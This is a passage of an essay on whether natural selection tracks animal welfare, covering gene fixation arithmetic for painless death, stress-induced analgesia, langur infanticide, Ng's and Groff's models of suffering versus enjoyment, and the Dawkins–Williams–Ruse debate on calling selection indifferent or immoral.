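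This is the chance for one new copy, but the same mutation may happen again. If it happens in one gene copy in a million each generation, a new copy will appear about every 50 generations, and one will become universal about once in a million generations. Many kinds of animal have existed for longer than that. So if a single gene were enough to make deaths painless, a species could acquire it by luck.

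If a mechanism for painless death needed many new genes, its parts would not improve fitness either before or after it was complete, unlike the small improvements that built the eye. Mutations that broke the parts could therefore spread as easily as mutations that made them. It is also much easier to break a gene than to make one that does something new. Suppose the mechanism needs ten genes, and mutations that break each one are a hundred times as common as mutations that restore it. Each gene would then work about 1 per cent of the time. If the genes came and went independently, all ten would work together about once in 10²⁰ occasions, so the complete mechanism would practically never exist.

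Bodies already make their own painkillers, so perhaps one or two mutations could release them at the point of death, but the animal would also need some way to detect that point. Heavy bleeding, exhaustion and a predator's teeth in the neck are signs that death is likely, yet animals with all of these signs sometimes get away. A gene that responded to such signs would sometimes relieve an animal that could still have escaped. If the relief also made the animal stop struggling, fewer copies of the gene would be passed on.

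Even very rare mistakes make a large difference. Suppose the relief comes too early in 1 carrier in 100, and each of these animals loses a 5 per cent chance of escape as a result. If an animal that escapes can expect the average number of offspring, the gene reduces its carriers' reproduction by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent, which is too small a loss for field biologists to measure.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, worked out the chance that a new gene becomes universal when it has a small effect on reproduction. If one copy changes an animal's expected offspring by a proportion *s*, and *N* animals breed, the chance is

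*U* = (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*)).

As *s* approaches zero, *U* approaches 1/(2*N*), the 1 in 20,000 we started with. With *s* = −0.0005 and *N* = 10,000, the numerator is about −0.001 and the denominator about −485 million, so *U* is about 2 in a trillion. The gene's chance is 24 million times smaller than if it never made a mistake. With mutation at the same rate as before, the species would have to wait about 24 trillion generations.

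This figure comes from Kimura's formula, which assumes that one copy of the gene lowers an animal's fitness by 0.05 per cent and two copies lower it by twice as much. If two copies lower fitness no more than one does, the chance rises to about 1 in 120 million. If one copy has no effect and two lower fitness by 0.05 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 23 million.

The other assumption is that all 10,000 animals count equally in the lottery. In most real species a few animals have many offspring and others have none, so luck has as much influence as it would in a smaller population where everyone had the same prospects. Geneticists call the size of that smaller population the effective population size. Johri, Pouyet and Charlesworth (2026), in *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations*, give a version of Kimura's formula that keeps the two sizes apart, and it produces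 these results for 10,000 animals:

| Effect of one copy on expected offspring | Effective population size | Chance that a new copy becomes universal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 1 in 20,000 |
| Loss of 0.05% | 10,000 | 2 in a trillion |
| Loss of 0.05% | 5,000 | 1 in 44 million |
| Loss of 0.05% | 1,000 | 1 in 64,000 |
| Gain of 0.05% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The figure of 2 in a trillion is therefore very sensitive to the assumptions behind it. With an effective size of 1,000, chance largely outweighs such a small disadvantage, and the gene does about a third as well as a harmless one. But none of these changes makes selection favour painless death. At best they leave it to chance, which can't assemble anything complicated.

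The last row of the table shows relief that helps an animal reproduce. If a gene numbed an injured animal enough for it to run on a damaged leg, and this raised its carriers' expected offspring by the same 0.05 per cent, each new copy would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming universal. That is nearly 500 million times the chance of the gene that makes animals give up slightly too soon. Every later mutation that improved the relief would also have an advantage, so selection could build a complex mechanism. If animals have ways of suppressing their own pain, we should expect these to work when relief can still increase their expected offspring.

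### When injured animals feel less pain

Animals do have such mechanisms. Sudden stress can make an animal less sensitive to pain, an effect biologists call stress-induced analgesia. *Effects of Stress Exposure to Pain Perception in Pre-Clinical Studies*, a review, attributes the effect mainly to opioids and cannabis-like substances that the body releases, and says that it lets an injured animal deal with a threat. Nesse and Schulkin likewise write that endorphins, which are some of the body's own opioids, reduce pain in severe danger, when an animal has to act despite tissue damage. *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* adds that the ability to raise or lower sensitivity to pain is widespread among animal species, which suggests that it has a function.

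In 1857 the explorer and missionary David Livingstone published a famous account of being attacked by a lion. It seized him by the shoulder and shook him, and he wrote that he felt dreamy, without pain or terror, though he knew exactly what was happening. He thought that all animals killed by carnivores might enter this state, and he took it as a mercy of the Creator that made death less painful.

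But Livingstone survived, because the lion let go of him to attack other men and then collapsed from its gunshot wounds. Only survivors can describe being in a lion's jaws, so their reports can't show that the relief exists to ease death. Calmness may even help an animal escape. Some ducks go limp when a fox catches them and fly off once it puts them down. If lions also loosen their grip on prey that stops moving, selection could favour Dawkins's tranquillising gene after all, because the gene would sometimes save the gazelle.

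Henry Beecher, an American army doctor in the Second World War, found that about three quarters of the badly wounded soldiers he questioned did not want anything for pain. The simplest explanation, that pain is suppressed to help the injured escape, doesn't fit them, because they were already in hospital with nothing to run from. Beecher suggested that the wound meant something good to them, since it took them out of the fighting alive. The pain suppression might also have outlasted the danger. In either case, these men had a reasonable prospect of recovery.

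Experiments show that stress can relieve pain, but less consistently than the stories suggest. Du, Yu and colleagues (2022, *The Contributions of Mu-Opioid Receptors on Glutamatergic and GABAergic Neurons to Analgesia*) made male mice swim for different lengths of time, then measured how long they took to flick their tails away from heat. A moderate swim produced relief that depended on one of the brain's main opioid receptors, but a very short or prolonged swim did not, although all three increased the release of an endorphin. Bruehl, Morris and al'Absi (2022, *Stress-induced analgesia*) found that sudden stress lowered the first rating volunteers gave to a series of painful stimuli. It didn't change how quickly the pain built up, and the effect didn't depend on the body's opioids.

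*Quality of Death in Fighting Bulls during Bullfights* reports on blood samples from bulls at four stages of a bullfight. The concentration of a substance from which the body makes endorphins was six times as high after the final sword thrust as when the bulls entered the ring. This might mean that dying bulls feel less pain, but the study did not measure pain, and higher hormone levels do not always bring relief. Du's mice also released more endorphin after a prolonged swim but got no opioid relief from it.

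Dawkins may still be too pessimistic about gazelles. He argues that selection does not favour starting to relieve pain once death is certain. But it does not favour ending relief at that point either. If a gazelle's body begins to suppress pain during the chase, while she can still get away, the effect may well last until she dies. Some animals that die quickly and violently may therefore suffer less than their injuries suggest, as a by-product of a response that helped other animals survive. This would do little for an animal that dies slowly. An elephant may take weeks to starve, and according to the review of stress and pain, long-lasting stress tends to increase sensitivity to pain.

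To show that animals had relief for its own sake, biologists would have to separate it from relief that helps them survive. Relief that helps an animal escape should begin quickly in danger and fade once the animal is safe, because pain then protects the wound. Low pain in dying animals wouldn't be enough evidence, since the relief could be left over from an attempt to escape. Stronger evidence would be relief that increased as the chance of escape fell and was greatest in animals that could no longer move, in a species where going limp never saved an animal and relatives gained nothing. The prolonged swim in Du's experiment may have been more hopeless than the moderate one, and it brought no opioid relief, but those mice weren't dying.

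Elephants would make a better test, in principle. Prolonged starvation can itself reduce appetite, so an old elephant that had stopped feeling hungry would prove little. But suppose an elephant's hunger and distress stopped because it had lost its last teeth, while an equally starved younger elephant that still had teeth went on suffering. Suffering would then depend on whether food could still save the animal. A single case might be luck, or a side effect of a gene that was useful earlier in life. But if biologists found elaborate mechanisms of this kind in many unrelated species, they would have good reason to doubt that natural selection was the whole explanation.

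## How far fitness and welfare come apart

What an old elephant feels as she starves cannot change how many young she leaves. But most animals spend their days looking for food, avoiding danger and trying to breed, and how well they manage affects both their fitness and how they feel. So fitness might still be a rough guide to welfare, if animals that reproduce successfully generally have better lives.

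### Where the two go together

A young starling that finds plenty of food and avoids hawks has a better life and is more likely to breed than one that doesn't. Disease usually makes an animal feel worse and reproduce less. Parents that feed and protect their chicks leave more descendants, and the chicks are warm and full.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1995) argues in *Towards Welfare Biology* that pleasure and pain help animals choose what to do. Genes can't contain an instruction for every situation an animal may meet. Oystercatchers, for example, have to learn how to open mussels, and many slow learners die. But those that learn can use the same skill on other shellfish, which a fixed instinct probably wouldn't have allowed. An animal that chooses what to do needs a way to compare its options. In his view, pleasure and pain provide one, because animals evolved to enjoy what helped their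 ancestors reproduce and to suffer from injuries and hunger.

He even lists effects on fitness among the signs that scientists could use to assess an animal's welfare. This often seems reasonable. If the antelopes on one side of a fence are thin, sick and losing their calves, they are probably having a worse time than the healthy ones on the other side.

Eating can be rewarding for an animal without making its life good. Suppose one animal feels +10 when it eats and +2 when it goes hungry, while another feels −2 and −10. Both gain 8 units by eating, so they have the same incentive to look for food, but the second animal feels bad even when it eats. What an animal finds rewarding also reflects what helped its ancestors' genes, which may be very bad for other animals.

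### Langurs and ground squirrels

In the 1970s the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy studied Hanuman langurs, a kind of monkey, at Abu in Rajasthan, India. A troop usually had several females and one breeding male, whom bachelor males regularly tried to overthrow. *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors' Progeny by Replacement Mates* reports that whenever a newcomer took over, the nursing infants soon disappeared. Hrdy or a local informant saw new males kill infants only a few times, but she inferred that they had probably killed the others too.

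Her explanation was that nursing delays a female's return to fertility. A new male may have only a short time before another replaces him, and he can father the mother's next infant sooner by killing her current one, which is unlikely to be his.

The male gains little time by killing an infant. Around Jodhpur in Rajasthan, researchers found that females gave birth again about two months earlier on average after an infanticide. The infant loses its whole life, and its mother loses all the effort she has put into raising it. Williams describes this as a major loss for the female and a minor gain for the male, and says the outcome depends on might, not on the net cost or benefit.

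Other females often help a mother fight off a male trying to kill her infant. By Hamilton's rule, the infant's grandmother or full aunt has half as much at stake as its mother, because her relatedness to it is a quarter instead of a half. If the male kills the infant anyway, the mother soon mates with him. Williams points out that if infanticide raises a male's fitness even slightly, it is in her genetic interest to have a son who will kill some other mother's infant. Selection therefore won't necessarily remove the behaviour just because females lose by it.

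Later researchers have tested Hrdy's explanation. *The Older the Better*, a study of captive macaques, lists three of its predictions: the killing shortens the mother's wait for her next birth, the victim is unrelated to the killer, and the killer fathers the next infant. *DNA analyses support the hypothesis that infanticide is adaptive in langur monkeys* (Borries, Launhardt and colleagues, 1999) reports 16 cases of attempted or successful infanticide with DNA from both the male and the infant. The male was not the infant's father in any of them. It also gives evidence about four births that followed a killing, and the presumed killer was the likely father each time.

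This is good evidence for Hrdy's explanation, although four births is a small number. Five of the twelve killings that observers recorded around Jodhpur also don't fit it, and the victims of those five were more than eight months old. In *Female Resistance to Invading Males Increases Infanticide in Langurs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2011) suggested that infanticide in the two species of snub-nosed langur they studied might be more of an accident than a goal. The new male seemed to want all the females for himself, including nursing mothers, and experienced mothers who accepted him soon after his arrival usually kept their infants. If they are right about these species, selection may have favoured the male's drive to monopolise females rather than a tendency to kill, but an infant that dies because of this drive is no better off.

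People rarely see infanticide happen, so its frequency is hard to estimate. At Ramnagar in southern Nepal, observers saw 25 attacks on 11 infants over about six years but only one killing. From this and other evidence, Borries estimated that infanticide caused between 31 and 63 per cent of deaths in the first two years of life (*Infanticide in seasonally breeding multimale groups of Hanuman langurs*). Infanticide is rare in most primates but accounts for up to 64 per cent of infant deaths in some species, according to *On the evolution of sexual receptivity in female primates*.

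Ground squirrels kill one another's young for other reasons. Williams reports that in a colony studied by the biologist Paul Sherman, members of the same species killed about 8 per cent of the young. A male would raid a nest and eat one of them. A female would kill a competitor's whole litter and leave the bodies, so she presumably gained by reducing competition for herself and her own young. In either case, the victims' mother lost some or all of her litter.

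### Mates and siblings

Two animals that breed together both benefit from having healthy young, but they are usually unrelated, so what is good for one's genes can be bad for the other's. One mating may be enough to fertilise all a female's eggs, while a male can often have more offspring by mating with more females. Williams's example is a tank of guppies, where the display that people find attractive consists of males constantly pursuing females that are trying to avoid them. Groups of male mallards sometimes attack an unguarded female so persistently that she drowns. Her death raises nobody's fitness, but a male that joins such attacks may still father more ducklings over his life than one that doesn't.

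Males also hurt each other. Among large mammals with horns or antlers, fights over females may kill or seriously injure 5 to 10 per cent of adult males every breeding season.

The biologist Robert Trivers showed in 1974 that there should be conflict even between a mother and her young. Suppose a mother cat could give a kitten another week of milk. This would raise the kitten's expected number of offspring by *b*, but it would weaken the mother and reduce the expected number of offspring of her next litter by *c*. She is equally related to all her kittens, so selection favours weaning as soon as *c* is greater than *b*. The kitten shares only half its genes by descent with a full sibling, so selection favours its demanding milk until *c* is greater than 2*b*, or 4*b* if the next litter has a different father. When *c* is between *b* and the kitten's limit, the mother tries to stop and the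 kitten cries for more, and at least one of them won't get what would be best for its genes.

Some animals kill their siblings directly. Valerie Gargett watched a black eagle chick attack its smaller nestmate hundreds of times over three days, until the smaller chick died of its wounds and starvation. A gene for attacking a sibling can spread even though it leaves fewer survivors. Suppose, with invented figures, that each chick has a 45 per cent chance of surviving to breed if they share the nest, and that killing the smaller one raises the larger one's chance to 75 per cent. The killer gains 30 points and loses only 22.5, half of its sibling's 45, because full siblings share half their genes. Its inclusive fitness rises, but the expected number of surviving chicks falls from 0.9 to 0.75, and the smaller chick has a short and painful life.

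### Contraception and a Dutch sperm donor

A couple who have two children and could afford to raise more may use contraception for the next twenty years because they are tired, want more time for the children they have, or would like to do something else. Unless having fewer children leads to more grandchildren, this lowers their fitness. Someone who took fitness as a standard of goodness would have to call their choice bad, however well it worked out for the family.

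Anyone who thinks that whatever natural selection favours is good would have to admire a Dutch sperm donor who had fathered at least 550 children by April 2023, when a court in The Hague ordered him to stop donating. Few men in history have probably had more children. Dutch guidelines set a limit of 25 children per donor, and he had lied to prospective parents about how many he already had. The judges were concerned about the effects on children who would discover that they had hundreds of half-siblings.

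Many of the parents were no doubt happy to have a child, and many of the children may be glad to be alive. But by a fitness standard, the lies and the distress that followed would count against the donor's conduct only if they reduced the number of his descendants. That could happen if, for example, half-siblings met as adults, had children together and passed on a genetic disease. If the number never fell, the only thing to criticise by this standard would be the court's decision to stop him.

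Fitness and welfare can diverge without modern technology, as when langurs kill infants and eagle chicks kill their siblings. A defender of fitness might argue that it was a better guide in our ancestors' surroundings, and that clinics and contraceptive pills are too recent for selection to have adapted us to them. This may be true of sperm donation, but it does not explain the killings by langurs and eagle chicks.

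### Two survivors out of ten thousand

Most animals don't live long enough for these conflicts to matter much to them. A table that Ng reproduces lists 6,000 to 20,000 eggs per brood for a female bullfrog and at least half a million per release for an American oyster, compared with four to six per clutch for a starling.

Suppose a pair of frogs produces 10,000 young over a lifetime. If the population is stable, on average two will survive and breed, replacing their parents. Most of the other 9,998 will die very young. If three of every pair's young bred instead, the population would grow by half in each generation and would be more than 3,000 times as large after twenty generations. Hunger, disease or predators would stop this growth long before then. Dawkins likewise argues that times of plenty allow the population to grow "until the natural state of starvation and misery is restored."

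These deaths happen because parents have so many young, and selection can favour having many even when most of them suffer. Ng illustrates this with an asexual population in which each adult has ten young, three of which survive to reproduce. He assumes a lifetime welfare of +2 for each survivor and −1 for each that dies early, so the ten young have a total welfare of 6 − 7 = −1. If each adult had only five young, two of which survived, the total would be 4 − 3 = +1.

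The animals with ten young are fitter, because their numbers treble every generation while the others' only double. Starting from equal numbers, with nothing limiting growth, they would outnumber the others by about 58 to 1 after ten generations. The example shows that the variant that spreads fastest can make lives worse in total, though Ng made up the welfare figures, so they aren't evidence about any real species. Ng adds that in a standard model of competing species, birth rates don't affect the size each population settles at. So a species could have lower birth rates and far fewer early deaths without having fewer members.

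### Ng's model and the step that failed

Ng also tried to show that suffering should exceed enjoyment in nature generally, a claim he called the Buddhist Premise. His argument is more interesting than an appeal to the number of deaths because it considers how selection might adjust what animals feel.

In Ng's model, an animal either succeeds in breeding and gets an amount of enjoyment *E*, or fails and gets an amount of suffering *S*, with *n* failures for every success. Both feelings use resources such as energy, *C*ₑ for each success and *C*ₛ for each failure. An animal's incentive to try hard is the difference between succeeding and failing, *E* + *S*. Ng assumes that selection makes this incentive as large as possible for a given total resource use, *C*ₑ + *nC*ₛ.

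He also assumes that enjoyment and suffering depend on cost in the same way, and that each has diminishing returns, so the more an animal's body already spends on a feeling, the less extra feeling it gets from spending a little more. With these assumptions, the incentive is greatest when

*nE*′ = *S*′,

where *E*′ and *S*′ are the extra enjoyment and suffering from a small increase in cost. Making each failure a little worse adds to the cost *n* times, because there are *n* animals that fail. Selection therefore favours spending less on suffering when failure is common, and each failing animal suffers less than each successful one enjoys. Ng was surprised to find this, and described it as a kind of "God-made" fairness between species.

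The mathematics is correct up to this point, but Ng's next step is not. He argued from a graph that total suffering, *nS*, must still be greater than *E* because there are so many failures. Ng and Zach Groff corrected this error 24 years later in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng 2019). Their counterexample makes feeling equal to cost raised to the power 3/4, which has diminishing returns, as Ng's argument required. The condition above then gives *C*ₑ = *n*⁴*C*ₛ, so *E* = *n*³*S*. With two failures for every success, the successful animal's enjoyment is 8*S* and the total suffering is 2*S*.

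They also worked out what Ng should have assumed. The condition *nE*′ = *S*′ means that *n* = *S*′/*E*′. If we put this into *nS* > *E*, we get

*SS*′ > *EE*′.

Each side of the inequality is half the rate at which the square of the feeling rises with cost. Each failure has a lower cost than each success, so the inequality holds if the square of the feeling, like the feeling itself, has diminishing returns. This is a stronger requirement than the one Ng started with. For example, if feeling is the square root of cost, its square is the cost itself, which rises at a constant rate, and total suffering equals total enjoyment.

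The table applies their condition to a species with two failures for every success, and to the frogs, which have 9,998 failures for every two successes.

| How feeling depends on cost | Total suffering with 2 failures per success | Total suffering with 4,999 failures per success |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth root | 1.6 times total enjoyment | About 290 times total enjoyment |
| Square root | Equal to total enjoyment | Equal to total enjoyment |
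| Power of 3/4 | A quarter of total enjoyment | One 25-millionth of total enjoyment |

All three rows satisfy Ng's original assumptions. The last figure suggests we shouldn't take the model too literally, since each frog that bred would have to enjoy itself about 125 billion times as much as each dying tadpole suffered.

Groff and Ng think a logarithmic function may be closest to the truth, because people's perception often works roughly like that. Someone who can just tell a 10-centimetre line from an 11-centimetre one needs a difference of about 10 centimetres when the lines are a metre long. They suggest that feeling might equal ln(*αC* + 1), where *C* is the amount of resources used to produce it and *α* sets how much feeling a given amount produces. If *M* is the average amount of resources each animal has for feelings, and there are two failures for every success, total suffering is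 greater than total enjoyment when *αM* is above 5/3 and smaller when it is below. Nobody knows how to measure *αM* in a frog. Groff and Ng conclude that we can't work out from evolutionary theory alone whether there is more suffering or enjoyment in nature, though they find that animals with more intense feelings may be more likely to suffer more than they enjoy.

Groff wrote in a blog post, *How much do wild animals suffer* (2019), that few people used Ng's technical argument in conversation, but that many had unknowingly relied on it by citing several sources that all cited Ng. He also stressed that the new paper doesn't show that enjoyment predominates. Ng also made a simpler argument, which the correction doesn't refute. He found it hard to imagine an animal having a good life if it starved or was killed by a predator before it was old enough to breed.

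### Does common suffering become mild?

*Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, an essay from February 2026, argues against relying on the corrected model to conclude that selection makes suffering mild wherever it is common. It grants that this is plausible for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and gain little by protecting their legs. But a sea turtle that survives its first dangerous weeks may live for another 50 to 80 years and will need its flippers all that time. As with the gazelles, only the hatchlings that escape pass on their response to injury, so that response can stay strong even if birds eat most hatchlings.

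Hunger and fear are even less likely to fade. A painful injury can teach an animal to avoid something, and more pain may add little once it has learned. But an animal needs hunger to keep it foraging, however often it has been hungry before. The essay also mentions arthritis and internal parasites, which can cause pain for years even though the animal can do nothing about them. No equally common condition leaves animals extremely happy for years, perhaps because an animal in constant bliss would neglect what it must do to reproduce.

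These are good reasons to distrust the model as a guide to particular kinds of suffering. They don't restore Ng's original conclusion, because we still wouldn't know how much enjoyment there is to weigh against the suffering. Groff thinks such arguments deserve little weight. The essay recommends looking closely at the lives of representative animals, which would be slow. Groff and Ng say that nearly all research on how humans affect nature is about species and ecosystems. Sandler and Palmer (2025) likewise note in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering* that conservationists have historically paid little attention to individual animals.

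### Which animals can feel, and when?

The deaths in a frog pond involve suffering only if frogs and tadpoles are sentient. Ng discusses behaviour that makes some biologists doubtful about animal minds. A frog snaps only at small moving things, so it may starve while surrounded by motionless insects. A goose rolling an egg back to her nest continues the rolling motion even if someone takes the egg away. But Ng warns against concluding that these animals feel nothing, since much human behaviour is equally automatic.

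Researchers disagree most about the animals that contribute most to total welfare. *Three preconditions for helping wild animals at scale* notes that the most abundant groups include fish and invertebrates, which many people have assumed are not sentient. Ben Diggles and colleagues defended such doubts in 2024. Reviews by Lynne Sneddon in 2019, Jonathan Birch and colleagues in 2021 and Matilda Gibbons and colleagues in 2022 found that sentience is more likely in many of these animals than people usually think. The evidence may improve, because scientific interest in animal emotions, which the behaviourists largely ignored, has grown steadily in recent decades, according to Veit's *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom* (2025).

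In *Was Evolution Worth It?*, the philosopher Guy Kahane argues that the strength of the case that evolution has produced more bad than good depends on which animals are sentient. He thinks the case is somewhat weaker if only mammals are sentient, and nearly conclusive if fish are too. Fish probably appeared about 480 million years ago, whereas the early relatives of mammals appeared about 200 million years ago, and fish tend to have enormous numbers of young. His view of the case with fish included seems too confident, because we can't infer how much each fish feels from the number that die young.

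Counting eggs may also greatly exaggerate how many animals ever suffer, because many may die before they become sentient. Suppose 9,000 of the frogs' 10,000 young die as eggs, and eggs can't feel anything. Then only 998 sentient animals die for every two that breed, about a tenth as many as we first counted. If tadpoles can't feel anything until they are several weeks old, the number will be smaller still.

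### How to weigh a short life

Even if we knew that a young fish was sentient, we would still have to decide how to weigh its death against the rest of its life. *Most animals have bad lives*, a post from August 2025, argues that a painful death can outweigh a mostly pleasant life, just as a day that ends with ten minutes of torture is bad even if the rest was nice. A commenter on *Why we need to resist the idea of net negative lives* suggested instead that an animal's ordinary days of eating, sleeping and growing might be fulfilling enough to outweigh a brief death.

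Suppose the fish gets one unit of pleasure an hour from feeding and takes ten minutes to die. If it has lived for an hour, the pain of dying outweighs the pleasure of feeding if it is more than six times as intense. If the fish has lived for a day, the pain has to be more than 144 times as intense, and after a year, more than 50,000 times. Whether the fish's life contains more pleasure than pain therefore depends on how long it lived and on how bad the worst pain is compared with ordinary pleasures, which people find hard to judge even in their own lives.

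Some people would also count the years of life the fish lost as bad. Kahane replies that death is usually bad because it prevents good things, and that missing out on good things doesn't add anything bad to the world. He therefore thinks a short life that ends painlessly has little value but isn't terrible. People who think a young animal has a claim to a full life will disagree, and measuring the animal's pain more accurately won't settle the dispute.

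Biologists may eventually find that enjoyment greatly exceeds suffering in nature, but they would have learned this by studying how animals feel, and fitness would still be a poor measure of welfare. Moore allowed that being more evolved might regularly accompany being better. But a useful sign has to change when the thing it indicates changes, and fitness and welfare often change in opposite directions. Female langurs give birth again sooner if a new male kills their infants, so a warden who judged a troop by how soon its females gave birth again would think it was doing better after the killings.

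## Whether selection is indifferent, evil or good on the whole

Richard Dawkins calls natural selection indifferent, George Williams calls it immoral, and several of Williams's critics think it is good on the whole. They mostly accept the same biology, including how caterpillars and infant langurs die, but they disagree about what has value. They also disagree about what they are judging, which may be how selection works, what it does to animals or what it has produced.

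### Dawkins and Yudkowsky on indifference

Dawkins tries to work out what natural selection maximises by asking what an animal's designer could have wanted, as an engineer might ask about an unfamiliar machine. Cheetahs and gazelles look designed for opposite ends, like Yudkowsky's foxes and rabbits. Dawkins wonders whether a god who made both would be a sadist who enjoys watching the chase. The only goal that fits both animals is the survival of DNA.

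Dawkins has good reason to call natural selection indifferent and not cruel. A process that favoured suffering would presumably torment animals even where this did nothing for their genes, and it would not have given injured animals natural painkillers that help them escape. A kind process would have numbed caterpillars before wasp larvae began to eat them. Dawkins concludes that nature is "neither against suffering nor for it". He doesn't think this makes the facts any milder, and he calls the yearly total of suffering in the wild "beyond all decent contemplation".

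Yudkowsky agrees, and stresses that there is nobody in the process we could persuade to show an animal mercy. Carlsmith notes that atheists can react to this differently. Many secular people see reality as neither sacred nor horrifying, but Yudkowsky mistrusts it, because something that doesn't care about us may still eat us or our children. Carlsmith thinks some of the fear of artificial intelligence, including Yudkowsky's, comes from the same mistrust.

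Selection is indifferent only in the sense that a wall is: it can't care about anything. A nurse who ignores a patient's screams is indifferent in a different sense, and we blame her because she could have cared. Dawkins blurs the two senses when he uses words like "callous" and "pitiless" for selection.

### Mill and Huxley against imitating nature

John Stuart Mill condemned nature in his essay "Nature", which he wrote in the 1850s, before he could have read the *Origin*. It was published in 1874, after his death. Mill asked what people could mean by saying we should follow nature. If "nature" means everything that happens, including what people do, we follow it whatever we do. If it means what happens without human help, we go against it whenever we drain a marsh or put a lightning rod on a roof, and nobody thinks that is wrong.

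Mill wrote that nearly everything we hang or imprison people for is among "nature's every day performances". He pointed out that nature kills every living thing, often after torturing it. He argued that anyone who copied nature would be a monster, though he was not blaming nature itself. He also argued that if a good being made the world, that being can't have been all-powerful. He thought people should try to improve the course of nature, not imitate it.

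T. H. Huxley defended a similar conclusion in his 1893 lecture at Oxford, now drawing on Darwin's theory. By the "cosmic process" he meant the evolution of the whole universe, which among living things takes the form of a struggle for existence. He pointed out that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do. He also rejected the response of Buddhists and Stoics, who saw how much suffering the world contains and tried to detach themselves from it. In the passage Williams uses as the epigraph to his own essay, Huxley says that a society makes ethical progress by fighting the cosmic process, not by imitating it, and still less by running away from it.

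In an introduction he added in 1894, Huxley compared society to a garden. A gardener changes the conditions to suit plants that would otherwise soon lose to the local weeds. A good society likewise tries to give people what they need to live, and so aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive." But gardeners also pull up their weaker plants. Huxley thought nobody was wise enough to choose which people to remove, and anyone who tried would destroy the sympathy that holds a society together.

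Huxley's verdict on nature was less clear than his advice. He wrote that the human conscience revolted against nature's "moral indifference" and found the cosmos guilty, but it is strange to call something guilty if it is merely indifferent. The philosopher Antony Flew thought Huxley should have stopped at calling nature neutral, while Williams thought he should have gone further in condemning it.

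### Williams on war and rattlesnakes

Williams considers Huxley's phrase "moral indifference" an understatement and proposes to replace it with "gross immorality". He defends the change by comparing natural selection with war. Wars begin for complicated reasons, and seldom because anyone consciously decided to do evil. Pacifists still call war immoral because it systematically produces results they find repugnant, and Williams says that natural selection is immoral in the same way. A male langur that kills an infant is doing what helped his ancestors breed, so such killings will continue for as long as they help males breed.

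Williams also thinks there is a moral difference between being struck by lightning and being struck by a rattlesnake. A rattlesnake's fangs, venom and muscles work together to poison a victim, and they exist because snakes that used them well left more young, whereas no part of a thunderstorm exists because it kills people. He says that "indifferent" might do for the weather, but that we need a stronger word for the living world.

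He supports this with a long list of killings. Large walleye, a North American fish, had eaten smaller walleye that had themselves eaten smaller ones, in a chain of at least four cannibals. Foxes in gull colonies often kill far more birds than they use. He also cites the claim that biologists who carefully watch a wild population for a thousand hours or more tend to record a death from fighting between neighbours. In Houston, which then had the highest murder rate of any major American city, a resident's chance of being murdered was 0.0003 a year, so someone would have to watch ten residents for three centuries to be likely to see one murder.

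The comparison with Houston is less striking once we allow for the number of animals. Biologists who watch 50 animals for 1,000 hours observe nearly six years of animal life. One killing in that time would make the rate several hundred times Houston's, but it would mean that neighbours killed about one animal in six every year. That can't be typical of most species, so biologists presumably watch larger groups, or watch when fights are most likely. But Williams's argument only requires that the killing be common and result from what selection favours, and the evidence from langurs and ground squirrels supports that.

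He thinks selection is no morally better if it sometimes works between groups and makes their members kinder to one another. The successful groups replace the others, so anyone who considered this an improvement would have to prefer systematic genocide to random murder.

Some biologists object to words like "slavery" and "rape" for what animals do, because human slavery depends so much on culture. Williams replies that nobody objects to "courtship", which depends on culture just as much. He also mentions a book on Antarctic penguins whose author decided that the crimes of gangs that attacked stray chicks should "find no place in this book". He is right that biologists shouldn't hide unpleasant behaviour. But there is a reason to be more careful with "rape" than with "courtship", because calling something rape normally accuses someone of wrongdoing.

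Like Huxley, Williams wants people to fight natural selection, and he sees no reason why anyone should care about the long-term spread of their own genes. The biologist Gunther Stent had complained that rebelling against our genes is a contradiction. Williams answers that people do it whenever they dye their hair or have their tonsils out.

### The replies in *Zygon*

*Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, published four replies alongside Williams's essay. In *Response to Williams*, Ruse (1988) agrees that Williams has refuted every sentimental picture of nature, but accuses him of committing the naturalistic fallacy in reverse. Ruse argues that if the facts of evolution can't show that something is right, they can't show that it is wrong either, and concludes that what evolution produces is morally neutral.

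The charge is unfair because Williams does not argue from biology alone. He also assumes that pain and early death are bad, a moral premise that Ruse presumably shares. Ruse's other objection is stronger. He says that only a being that can judge and intend can act rightly or wrongly, so a snake that strikes blindly is morally no different from lightning. That is why we excuse people who kill when they are too mentally ill to know what they are doing.

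In *Reply to Comments on "Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective"* (1988), Williams insists that he was speaking literally when he called fangs weapons. The snake's equipment matches in detail what an engineer would require of a device for injecting poison, whether a god or trial and error produced it. This is true, but it doesn't answer Ruse's point about blame. A court may acquit a man who shot someone during a delusion, even though his gun was designed for killing, and the acquittal doesn't make the death any less bad. Williams can therefore say that selection regularly does terrible harm, but the word "immoral" wrongly suggests that someone is at fault.

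Ruse also asks what Williams thinks of our moral sense, which evolution produced as well. If it is as selfish as everything else, we shouldn't rely on it to condemn nature. If it is good, then evolution produces some good things. Williams calls the moral sense an accidental capability, produced by a process that normally works against its use.

In *Befriending an Amoral Nature*, the theologian John Cobb (1988) says he thinks Williams takes the goodness of life for granted. He argues that if life were not good, nobody would have a reason to be horrified when animals destroy it, and a nuclear war would be an easy way to defeat the enemy. He suspects that Williams cherishes the variety of living things as much as he does, and evolution produced that variety.

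Horror at suffering doesn't depend on life being good, however, since pain can be bad even in a life that isn't worth living. People can also value a result and condemn how it came about. For example, we can condemn the use of slaves to dig a canal without wanting to fill it in.

Cobb has a better argument about alternatives. He thinks moral criticism should ask whether someone took the better of the options really open to them. Williams never says how else a rich living world could have arisen, whereas pacifists can usually say what people should do instead of going to war. Cobb says Williams's outrage would be justified if an all-powerful god had chosen natural selection, but neither of them believes in such a god. This is another good reason not to call selection immoral. It is a weaker reason not to call it bad, because an earthquake that kills a thousand people is bad even if nothing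 could have prevented it.

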